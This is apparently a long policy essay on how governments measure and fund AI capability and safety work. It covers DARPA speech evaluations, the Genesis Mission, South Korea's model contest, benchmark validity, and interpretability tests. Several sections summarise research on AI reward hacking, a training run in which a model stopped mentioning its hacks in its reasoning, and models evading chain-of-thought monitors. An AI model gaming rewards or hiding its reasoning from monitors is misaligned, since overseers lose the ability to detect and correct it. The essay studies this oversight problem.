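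Pretraining loss would have been a misleading summary of progress for much of that time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage, including training models to reason at length. An agency with an annual target for pretraining loss would have had to report almost no progress while its models were becoming much more useful.

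In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress does not show up in the loss. Among models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would not have appeared in the loss. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading private models. But the Swedish article *METR Proposes an Explanation for the Gap* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output.

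The timing is also open to dispute. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, an annual report would count work from 2024 and 2025 as progress made in 2026. Interpretability researchers also wait a long time for results, but the pretraining team had a sponsor that already knew which number to watch in the meantime.

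Pachocki's proposal would use a capability number to restrain AI development, so easily reported numbers don't have to favor faster progress. A limit on the loss would be easy to state, but Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the pace of progress, if his results carry over to private models. The limit would also give developers a reason to make the number look worse. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

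The best models are also making other capability measures harder to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Capability work may therefore lose some of its reporting advantage at the frontier, although chips will remain easy to count.

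### How shared tests brought the money back

Language researchers made it standard to test every system on the same data, unseen by the developers, largely because of a funding crisis. In 1966 a US government advisory committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal support for it collapsed. Three years later Pierce also attacked speech recognition researchers for behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers."

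DARPA funded a five-year speech program from 1971. It set numerical targets, including a 1,000-word vocabulary, and one system met them. But the teams built systems for different tasks and tested them on different sentences, so the results were hard to compare. When the program ended in 1976, DARPA did not fund a follow-on.

In the mid-1980s, a DARPA program manager named Charles Wayne tried another approach, which later became known as the shared-task or common-task method:

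1. DARPA defined one task, such as turning recorded speech into text.
2. Every team got the same recordings and correct transcripts to develop its system with.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, kept a separate set of recordings for the test.
4. The bureau scored every system in the same way and published the results.
5. The teams met to explain how their systems worked.

The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "launch the second ship today" and the system writes "lunch the ship today," it has made two errors in five words, a rate of 40 percent.

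The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked in these programs, credits the method with making it possible to fund the field again. DARPA's managers no longer had to trust an impressive demonstration, because a team could not choose its own test sentences. They could also show their superiors that error rates were falling from year to year. All the researchers could see which ideas had worked, and small teams without a DARPA contract could sometimes enter the evaluations. DARPA and NIST extended the method to extracting facts from news reports and searching large collections of documents.

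Some researchers disliked it from the start. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with constant tests and instructions. Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan raised a more serious objection in their 1996 paper *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. They argued that a new approach usually performs worse at first than a method that many teams have spent years tuning. A field that rewards each small drop in the error rate will therefore keep improving the old method and give up on new ones too early. The same problem appears in Manso's model, where a funder that stops paying after a first failure pushes researchers toward the known method.

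Bourlard and Morgan had been working on neural networks for speech when few others were. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft used a much deeper neural network to cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent, and most of the field soon switched. The shared test may have delayed neural networks by making their early results look poor, but once the networks worked, their results on it quickly settled the argument. It is uncertain how much the test contributed to the delay, because the later networks also needed computers that nobody had in 1996.

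The speech programs are good evidence that a field can lose its funding for lack of measurable results and regain it with a credible test. But a shared task needs a correct answer to score against. A careful listener can write one down for speech, while an interpretability researcher who proposes an explanation of a model's behavior usually has no correct explanation to compare it with.

### Targets in the United States and Europe

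President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up science by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers, datasets and laboratories in a single AI platform. The order gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, 120 days to plan which data and models to include, and 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments. The secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of the challenges.

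Officials could meet most of these deadlines by producing a document, and none required a discovery. The department's long-term goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which is much harder to check because economists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity. An exploratory safety program could, like Genesis, combine short-term steps that are easy to verify with a long-term goal that is not.

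The order required the secretary to report every year on the platform's operation, shared access, users, research results and partnerships. It also set security rules for people and data, but it did not require evidence that the AI systems behave as intended.

Genesis had deadlines before it had a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, drawn from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities. It will mostly help scientists use AI, so not all of it should be counted as work to make AI systems more capable.

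The European Commission's targets are more directly about size. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in 2026, offers time on public supercomputers to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories," computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and aimed to at least triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. A team could meet the parameter target with a poor model, and a site could have all its chips and still attract few users. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a European project may have legal safety duties even though its funding target includes no safety requirement.

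### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has published far more about how it judges progress. In June 2025 it began a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage. Surviving teams get advanced chips for training, and the government planned to raise this support from about 768 Nvidia B200s to about 1,000 after the second round.

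A high benchmark score has not been enough to keep a team in the program. Digital Today reported that in January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, which had passed the benchmark evaluation but failed the requirement that its model be independently developed. In August the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, which had the best benchmark results of the four remaining teams. After Motif asked for full disclosure, the ministry released every team's scores, which appear in the Korean article *Ministry Releases Detailed Scores* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026).

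| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

If the ministry had used benchmarks alone, Motif would have come first and LG would have been eliminated. A government can therefore run a capability contest without basing the result on benchmark scores alone. Ratings from ten outside experts, 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public decided this one. The experts gave the most weight to each project's expected wider impact.

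Safety counted for very little in the scores. The Korean article *Detailed Second-Round Results Released* (Seo, 2026) lists it as one of seven areas in a benchmark worth 15 points, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the areas were weighted equally, safety would be worth about 2 points out of 100. It could hardly have changed the result, because the best and worst teams were only about 0.7 points apart on the whole benchmark. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but under the published criteria a team earns points when its model passes a safety test and would gain nothing by learning why it passed.

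Much of the pressure for more precise numbers came from outside the ministry. In Seo's later Korean article *How Should the Third Evaluation Work?* (2026), one academic asked for clear targets and milestones so that companies could prepare and accept the result. Another wanted reproducible measurements of usability instead of a vote on impressions. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgment. Contestants who lose have good reason to distrust it. A government that holds a contest for safety grants could face the same demands, even if its officials were happy to rely on experts.

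Experts in the same article also warned against relying on one benchmark. Teams can tune a model to a familiar test without improving it much in other ways. One expert, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, proposed capping the weight of foreign indexes at 20 to 30 percent so that the national budget isn't optimized for a foreign leaderboard. According to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, the ministry already changes its criteria every six months as AI advances and calls them a "moving target." Frequent changes make tuning harder, but they also make rounds harder to compare.

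By October 2026 the Korean government was increasingly concerned that rapid AI advances worldwide had made the contest's original goals harder to reach, although the science minister denied that it was scrapping the project. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government would still choose two finalists in February 2027 and also planned a separate frontier program worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion).

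| Program | Target | Date | How officials judge progress | Safety results among the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Working AI platform for science; double research productivity | August 2026 for a first demonstration; a decade for productivity | Required lists, plans and a demonstration; annual report | No, only security rules |
| South Korea's foundation model contest | 95 percent of leading models' performance | Two finalists in February 2027 | Benchmarks, experts and users in the second round | Yes, about 2 points of 100 if areas have equal weight |
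| South Korea's frontier program | Frontier models for hard scientific problems and cybersecurity | Starts March 2027 | Not set out as of October 2026 | Not set out |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Open model with at least 400 billion parameters | Opened in 2026 | Model size and openness | None in the main target; AI Act duties are separate |
| EU computing sites | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each; triple data center capacity | Five to seven years from 2025 for capacity | Chips and capacity | None in the main target |

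### Whether the targets only record what governments want

These targets are consistent with a legibility bias, but also with the simpler explanation that governments want AI capability for economic and military reasons and then choose numbers to track it.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by demanding that America have the most powerful AI systems in the world. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan's 12 priority areas include computing, models, industry and defense. None has safety in its title, though an area such as "AI basic society" could include it.

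The American plan also recommends two kinds of research that are hard to report. It prioritizes research that could discover entirely new approaches to AI and advance its capabilities. A government that cared mainly about checkable results would likely neglect such work, so this recommendation favors the simpler explanation. The plan also calls for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, on the grounds that the military can't safely rely on systems whose behavior it can't predict. A government can therefore want exploratory safety research because it wants capability it can use. But recommendations don't commit money, so they are weaker evidence than the funding that later programs, such as AI Forge, award.

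South Korea's change of course is stronger evidence. In August 2026 the science minister said the contest's evaluation system was lagging behind global standards, yet officials planned a larger program before explaining how they would judge it. Choi Kyoung-jin, a Korean academic, told Lee that the government still needed to say clearly what the new program should achieve. The wish for a frontier model seems to have come first, because if officials had been funding AI mainly for the contest's good numbers, doubts about those numbers should have made them more cautious.

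The two explanations are harder to separate when the goal is itself a ranking. Becoming a top-three AI power partly means being ranked as one, and a vice minister said the country's position had strengthened because its models had narrowed the gap with the world's best. Metrics can also influence how teams pursue a goal that a government chose for other reasons. LG's co-head of research called a much larger model a necessary strategic choice for competing with global leaders. Choosing it may have been the best technical decision or the one that competing with those leaders rewards.

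A fairer test would hold the government's goal fixed and vary only how easy the work is to report. In a program meant to advance capability, experts could rate proposals for larger training runs and for untested methods before officials chose among them. The experts would have to rate the proposals on their likely value, ignoring how easy the results would be to report. If officials regularly picked training runs over untested methods with the same rating, the goal of advancing capability could not explain the preference, because both kinds of proposal would serve it.

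Another test is whether funding changes when a new way to measure safety appears but the government's goals stay the same. South Korea may offer a small example. Its AI Safety Institute had kept its evaluations of AI models private since opening in November 2024, but decided in June 2026 to publish them gradually (Lee, 2026, *AI Safety Institute Moves Toward Publishing Model Report Cards*, ZDNet Korea). If the ministry then gave safety more weight in its contest or its frontier program, without an accident or policy change to explain it, that would suggest the lack of public scores had been limiting support for safety. If the scores made no difference, the simpler explanation would be more plausible, at least for safety work that produces scores.

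## How far AI safety research can be measured

Testing an AI model produces scores that an agency can publish, but other safety research produces scores only after years of work, or never. This table ranks five kinds of safety research roughly from easiest to hardest to report, for teams that have had a productive year.

| Kind of research | What a funder would see after one year | What the funder still couldn't tell |
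|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and red-teaming | A score for each model, or a count of successful attacks | Whether real attackers would do better |
| Evaluations of a dangerous ability or tendency | Reports on named models, with a judgment of the risk | Whether the models behave the same way in real use |
| Verified components | Software with a computer-checked proof that it meets a specification | Whether the specification covers the failures that matter |
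| Interpretability | Papers and tools, sometimes with a test result | Whether an explanation is true, and how far it extends |
| Alignment theory | Definitions, proofs, counterexamples and abandoned ideas | Whether the theory applies to any system that people will build |

Even the results in the first row are ambiguous. If a red team reports 60 successful attacks one year and 40 the next, the models may have become safer or the team may have tried less hard. But the team can promise in advance to attack five named models and report the results, so its work fits easily into a budget request.

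The order would be different if a funder cared only about checking the finished result. A computer either accepts or rejects a proof, so a verified component is easier to check than a red team's report. But the component is harder to promise in advance, because engineers may not know how long the proof will take. Other specialists can check alignment theorists' proofs too, but it is harder to tell whether a correct theorem about idealized agents applies to the systems that companies train.

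### How much of the field already reports numbers

Most published safety research is easier to measure than the work at the bottom of the table. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used AI models to sort 69,290 papers by topic and method, covering ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years, 93.8 percent used automated metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 761 papers (34.9 percent), while alignment theory had only 37.

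These figures show that interpretability research can often be measured. Only about 135 safety papers used no automated metric, so even if all of them were about interpretability, the other 626 interpretability papers (82 percent of all interpretability papers) must have used one.

But conference papers are a skewed sample, because reviewers usually expect experiments and many alignment theorists publish on forums or their own websites instead. The survey therefore probably overstates how much of the whole field uses metrics. It also suggests that academic reviewers can favor measurable work without pressure from a budget office. The AI models also sorted the papers imperfectly, since they read only titles and abstracts. When a second model repeated part of the work, the two agreed 85 percent of the time on whether a paper's safety or ethics aim was central enough to count.

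A finished paper can also report a metric that the researchers couldn't have set as a target in their plan. An interpretability team might study a model's internal activity for eight months, find one interesting pattern and then design a test for it. The team couldn't have named that test in its funding request. So the survey is good evidence that other people can check much interpretability research once it is finished, but weak evidence that researchers could have promised the results two years earlier.

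The numbers also cover only a narrow part of safety research. About 1 percent of the safety papers studied people, 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 percent audited a deployed system. Among papers on AI ethics, the shares were 10.5, 4.8 and 4.9 percent. Silva argues that this focus on models leaves out harm to Black communities, which none of the safety abstracts mentioned. Few papers addressed the most severe risks. Deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and methods for controlling untrusted models accounted for 28 papers in total, although companies and government institutes publish much of their work on these subjects outside conferences.

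### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A metric helps a funder only if it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that many had weak links to real harm.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of 210 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that researchers had already defined | 81% | Can miss unexpected failures |
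| Relies mainly or entirely on pass/fail results | 79% | Counts a minor failure the same as a disastrous one |
| Uses a single exchange with the model | 68% | Misses harm that builds up over a conversation |
| Grounds its definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% | Most of the others depend on their designers' own idea of safety |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as a rough indication. They also show how a score can mislead even when the test works as designed. On one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests involving self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones. It failed about twice as often on hateful or toxic requests, which were also almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how often people make such requests gives,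 per 100,000 messages, about 1 unsafe answer to a self-harm request and 7 to hateful or toxic requests, a roughly sixfold gap before rounding.

That calculation still leaves out severity. One bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many hateful remarks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those had a firmer basis for the distinctions than the designers' judgment or a model's labels.

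Only two benchmarks tested for behavior that nobody had anticipated. For one, researchers had language models write many new tests and then looked for surprising results. Exploratory testing is therefore possible, but a funder who simply asks for safety benchmarks will probably get tests of familiar risks. Yu and colleagues warn that "legible metrics" can satisfy several groups while neglecting what matters most to the people affected.

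A narrow test can still find a real fault, but these weaknesses limit what a good score can show. If a model passes 50 tests of known risks, an official can reasonably conclude that its developers have dealt with those risks under test conditions, but would need other evidence to call the model safe.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve without any safety research. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested many language models on standard capability benchmarks, combined each model's results into one capability score, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including widely used tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, though others, such as some tests of bias, did not.

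A developer could therefore train a larger model and report the rise in its truthfulness score as safety progress. In a state AI project, the team that trains the model could claim credit for meeting part of the safety target as well as its own target. Money that a legislature set aside for safety might then pay for capability work without anyone falsifying a result.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may really make fewer false statements, which benefits their users. But that improvement would probably have come anyway, so it is a poor reason to spend a safety budget. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

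*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses the correlation in a theoretical plan for funding alignment research. AI companies would pay a fee when they cooperate, and the money would go to research that is as unrelated to capability as possible. In the model, research with a correlation of 0.8 produces only a fifth of the safety benefit that uncorrelated research would produce with the same money, and the rest of the money speeds up capability. If the correlation is too high, a larger fund can do more harm than good. The model treats a correlation between test scores as the share of money that leaks into capability, which is a large simplification.

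A government could use the correlation as a warning sign when it chooses safety benchmarks. But the calculation needs scores from many models, and theoretical alignment work produces none. If officials made a low correlation a condition of funding, alignment theorists would not qualify, however little their work helped capability.

Some safety measures get worse as models improve. Overseers can look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two abilities that each make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what its written reasoning shows.

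Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing. Further training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) could make models better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading what they write. No team could improve its results on these measures just by training a larger model. An agency that adopted them might have to tell the legislature every year that safety had declined, so officials who choose their own measures have a reason to pick others.

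### A training run that taught a model to keep quiet

Optimizing for a measure can also stop it from reflecting the behavior it was meant to track. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful answers, and a model sometimes earns the reward through an unintended shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

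Training can also reward or penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model to estimate the effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
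| Features of solutions that tend to accompany hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If a batch of tasks produced 100 hacks at the start, and hacks rose by the same 26 percent as suspicious features, the same batch would produce 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only words about hacking would have reported a 61 percent improvement while silent hacks quadrupled.

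In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. One small run is limited evidence, though, and the numbers could be quite different for a larger model or another kind of task.

If a funder had set a target of halving the mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning within a year, this team would have met it easily. The problem is worse than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, where rewarding one task only draws effort away from another. Here the pressure also made the measure less informative, because overseers read a model's reasoning partly to find out about shortcuts.

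But researchers found the problem by measuring. They checked the solutions as well as the reasoning and had another run for comparison. The case therefore supports using several measures, and not using some of them in training or as targets, rather than abandoning measurement.

Someone also has to think of the right measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was better at controlling its written reasoning than even the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it came out, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. Once a benchmark exists, testing the next model on it is specified safety research. Deciding that the ability mattered and working out how to test for it were probably much harder to put in a plan.

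### Attempts to score interpretability and theory

Interpretability results can be hard to report, but they can also be easy to overinterpret. If researchers find a part of a model that becomes active when the model writes about lying, an official may conclude that they have built a lie detector. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, use the term "explanation theater" for compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, and warn that these could give auditors false confidence. Tests can keep funders from being misled by such accounts, as well as help honest teams show progress.

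The most direct way to test a method for explaining neural networks is to try it on a network whose workings are already known. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023, turns a short, readable program into a neural network. Researchers can then compare a proposed explanation of the network with the original program. But these networks are much tidier than ordinary trained ones, so a method that explains them perfectly may fail on a trained network.

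In a 2025 test closer to practice, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, a result a legislator could easily understand. But it doesn't measure interpretability alone, because teams also questioned the model and searched its training data. The researchers had also planted the objective deliberately, and one that arose by accident might leave different traces or be something nobody would think to look for.

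Other tests need no complete answer in advance. A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together produce a particular behavior, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else:

1. They choose a task with a clear answer, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary."
2. They measure how strongly the whole model prefers "Mary" to "John."
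3. They replace the activity outside the proposed circuit with activity from a different sentence.
4. They measure how much of the preference remains.

If the model's preference is 4 points when the whole model is intact, 0 when researchers disrupt everything, and 3.2 when they keep only the circuit, the circuit recovers 80 percent of the behavior. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, uses measures like this to compare methods for finding circuits.

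MIB also tests whether methods can locate particular pieces of information inside a model. One popular tool it tested is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. Many teams had invested in the tool, so the result was useful to anyone deciding what to fund next.

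A high circuit score doesn't mean that anyone understands the circuit. Researchers might identify 200 connections that recover 80 percent of a behavior without knowing what those connections compute. Sengupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that several explanations may be valid for the same behavior, in which case even a very good score would not single out one of them. They also note that many metrics measure easier substitutes, such as sparsity (how few features are active), which reveal little about causes. All these tests require a behavior to be chosen first, so a team searching for unknown behaviors would have nothing to score until it found one.

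Researchers can also test whether an explanation is useful without settling whether it is true. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests how well different methods detect a concept in a model's activity and steer the model's writing toward it. The comparison included methods that don't look inside the model, and one of these, asking for the concept in the prompt, worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

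This kind of test is probably the most helpful to a funder, because it compares interpretability with the cheapest alternative, prompting. But prompting works well when the model cooperates, and safety researchers worry most about models that don't. Practical tests can also put a method at a disadvantage just because it is new, as the shared tests in speech recognition may have done to neural networks.

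Even alignment theory can become easier to measure. Researchers have long argued in words about which features of training would make an AI system's undesirable traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework that expresses these training pressures as quantities, and tests it on several training setups. It aims to give people a common way to compare and test the arguments by measurement. A funder can now ask for a further test of the framework, whereas a few years earlier it would have had to judge the informal arguments without knowing whether anyone would ever make them testable.

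### Solving only the problems that leaders can see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) applies the term "legible" to safety problems themselves, rather than to research and its results as above. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem is unsolved. One example is a model that helps people build biological weapons on request. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may go ahead with a release without solving it. A possible example is an AI system that faithfully enforces moral views that people would later regret.

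Research on a legible problem isn't always measurable. Anyone can see the danger of an AI system that disobeys its operators, but work on preventing this may produce nothing countable for years. Wei Dai's argument, which concerns what happens after researchers succeed, is therefore not a defense of all exploratory safety research.

The argument is that solving a visible problem removes a reason to delay release. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the hidden problems, so work on visible problems can have little value or even do harm. Suppose one visible problem will take six years to solve and one hidden problem will take five, with different people working on each.

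| What researchers do | Leaders wait until they see no open problems | Leaders release after four years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Release in year 6, with both problems solved | Release in year 4, with neither solved |
| Add people and solve the visible problem in four years | Release in year 4, with only the visible problem solved | Release in year 4, with only the visible problem solved |
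| Do the same, and also make the hidden problem visible | Release in year 5, with both problems solved | Release in year 4, with only the visible problem solved |

If leaders wait, extra work on the visible problem turns a safe release into an unsafe one, and making the hidden problem visible undoes that harm. Wei Dai concludes that making a hidden problem highly visible is almost as good as solving it. If leaders don't wait, the extra work is purely beneficial, and making the hidden problem visible helps only if it attracts enough researchers to solve it in time.

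Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler." Wei Dai replied that the argument still applied to whichever problems do delay a release. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument much narrower, limiting it to problems serious enough to stop a company or government that is in a hurry.

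Another reply was that visibility comes in degrees. Trying to solve part of a vague problem often helps people understand it, so working on a problem can make it more visible. Wei Dai summarizes a related point that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made about earlier work. Solving an obscure problem, such as aligning systems far more capable than today's, may first require practice on an obvious one, such as aligning current models. In that case, researchers who avoided the obvious problem would never acquire the skills for the obscure one.

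Some readers also questioned whether hidden problems deserve more attention. They may be hidden because nobody has found a convincing way for them to cause a disaster, and some will become obvious as AI systems improve. Wei Dai initially gave no examples, arguing that people who don't recognize a problem tend to dismiss it when they hear it described. This may be true, but without examples a funder can't tell a neglected danger from a mistaken one. Wei Dai later published a list of such problems.

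No one has tested the argument empirically, and its strength depends on how leaders make decisions. It would apply most clearly to a state AI project that published a fixed list of safety tests and released each model that passed. Researchers who helped a model pass its last remaining test would speed up its release. If the tests resembled the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, most would cover only risks that people had already defined. Exploratory researchers could add tests to the list by finding a new kind of failure that others could reproduce.

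In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai suggested that the most important hidden problem may be that decision-makers don't realize they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. An official who accepted this would still have to decide how long to delay a release because of dangers nobody had yet described, and would have no test result to justify the date.

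## What government AI safety programs ask for and fund

Three public programs show what officials ask for when they fund AI safety research. AI Forge, an American program for universities, opened in June 2026. Britain's Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026. Another British program, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 and changed direction in late 2025. All three invited research whose results are hard to promise, but they differ a good deal in what they want researchers to promise.

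### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with CAISI. It covers three fields that the 2025 AI Action Plan had named: interpretability, AI control (ways of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working while someone attacks it).

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report that sets out the research challenges, explains that military users need AI systems that meet strict certification standards and that may act too fast for people to supervise. DARPA's case for the program is that solving these problems brings companies no quick profit, so it expects industry to concentrate on other things and underfund this work. This is a modest claim, since several AI companies have their own interpretability teams. It resembles Vannevar Bush's argument for public science, and it conflicts with the idea that a government will fund only work that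 already has good quantitative results.

DARPA settled the research questions before it approached the universities that would answer them. Most of the challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. On June 1, DARPA published a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe their expertise and rank the three fields by interest. DARPA also asked for examples of research that had gone on to commercial or military use, and asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. It received nearly 130 responses.

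The first report listed 15 challenges, five in each field. These were the five for interpretability:

| Challenge | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predictions of how they behave under stress |
| Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | The root cause of a failure that appears only after many steps, found without looking inside the model |
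| Automated interpretability | Systems that explain a model to different kinds of users and keep checking their own explanations |
| Interpretability of AI agents | A record of an agent's goals, plans and memory that explains why it took a series of actions |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Ways to judge AI-generated science when it goes beyond human expertise |

At most three of these concern what happens inside a model. The second rules out access to the model's internals, and the fifth is mostly about checking scientific results. DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behavior, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. A university could therefore win an interpretability award without studying the inside of a neural network.

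Whatever method a team uses, DARPA wants its effectiveness measured through "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks." This seems to be a plain demand for checkable results, and for causal claims it is also good science. Suppose a team thinks it has found the mechanism that makes a logistics model ignore a warning, and the model fails in 20 of a benchmark's 200 situations. If the team can use its explanation to predict 15 of those 20 failures with few false alarms, it has probably found something real. But if someone can predict 14 just by looking at the model's past mistakes, the explanation adds very little for an operator, even if it is true.

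The requirement suits the later stages of an interpretability project much better than the early ones, because a team still looking for a mechanism has nothing to test yet. DARPA is fairly open about preferring later-stage work. For its first challenge, it wants to move causal interpretability from academic proofs of concept to mechanisms that operators can use to predict and audit a model's behavior.

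DARPA treats measurement as an unsolved problem, though. It warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false, leading people to trust a system too much. It also accepts that ordinary benchmarks are often too narrow for open-ended science, where success may depend on judgment or on confirmation that comes much later. The fifth challenge is for researchers to invent better methods, which nobody can specify in advance. Here an official's need for evidence created demand for exploratory research into what would count as evidence.

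#### One proposal per university

GovSignals, the company that runs the AI Forge program's website, lists the rules for choosing projects in *About AI Forge*. Each cycle, a university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the selection, sends the abstracts to the AI Forge Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners.

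If a university submits several abstracts, reviewers read only the first one that meets the requirements. A university with an interpretability group, two robustness groups and a control group therefore has to choose one, and its administration has to sign a letter endorsing the choice. For exploratory work, this may be the most important selection in the program, and it happens before anyone in government sees a proposal. An administrator who wants to win has good reason to back the team with the most convincing demonstration. But a university could instead ask a committee of specialists to choose the best science, and no public record shows which happens more often.

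The limit also has advantages. It keeps the council's reading down to about 130 abstracts, and it gives the University of Central Arkansas as many chances as MIT. A researcher whose own university picks someone else can still join another university's team, because that doesn't count against the limit.

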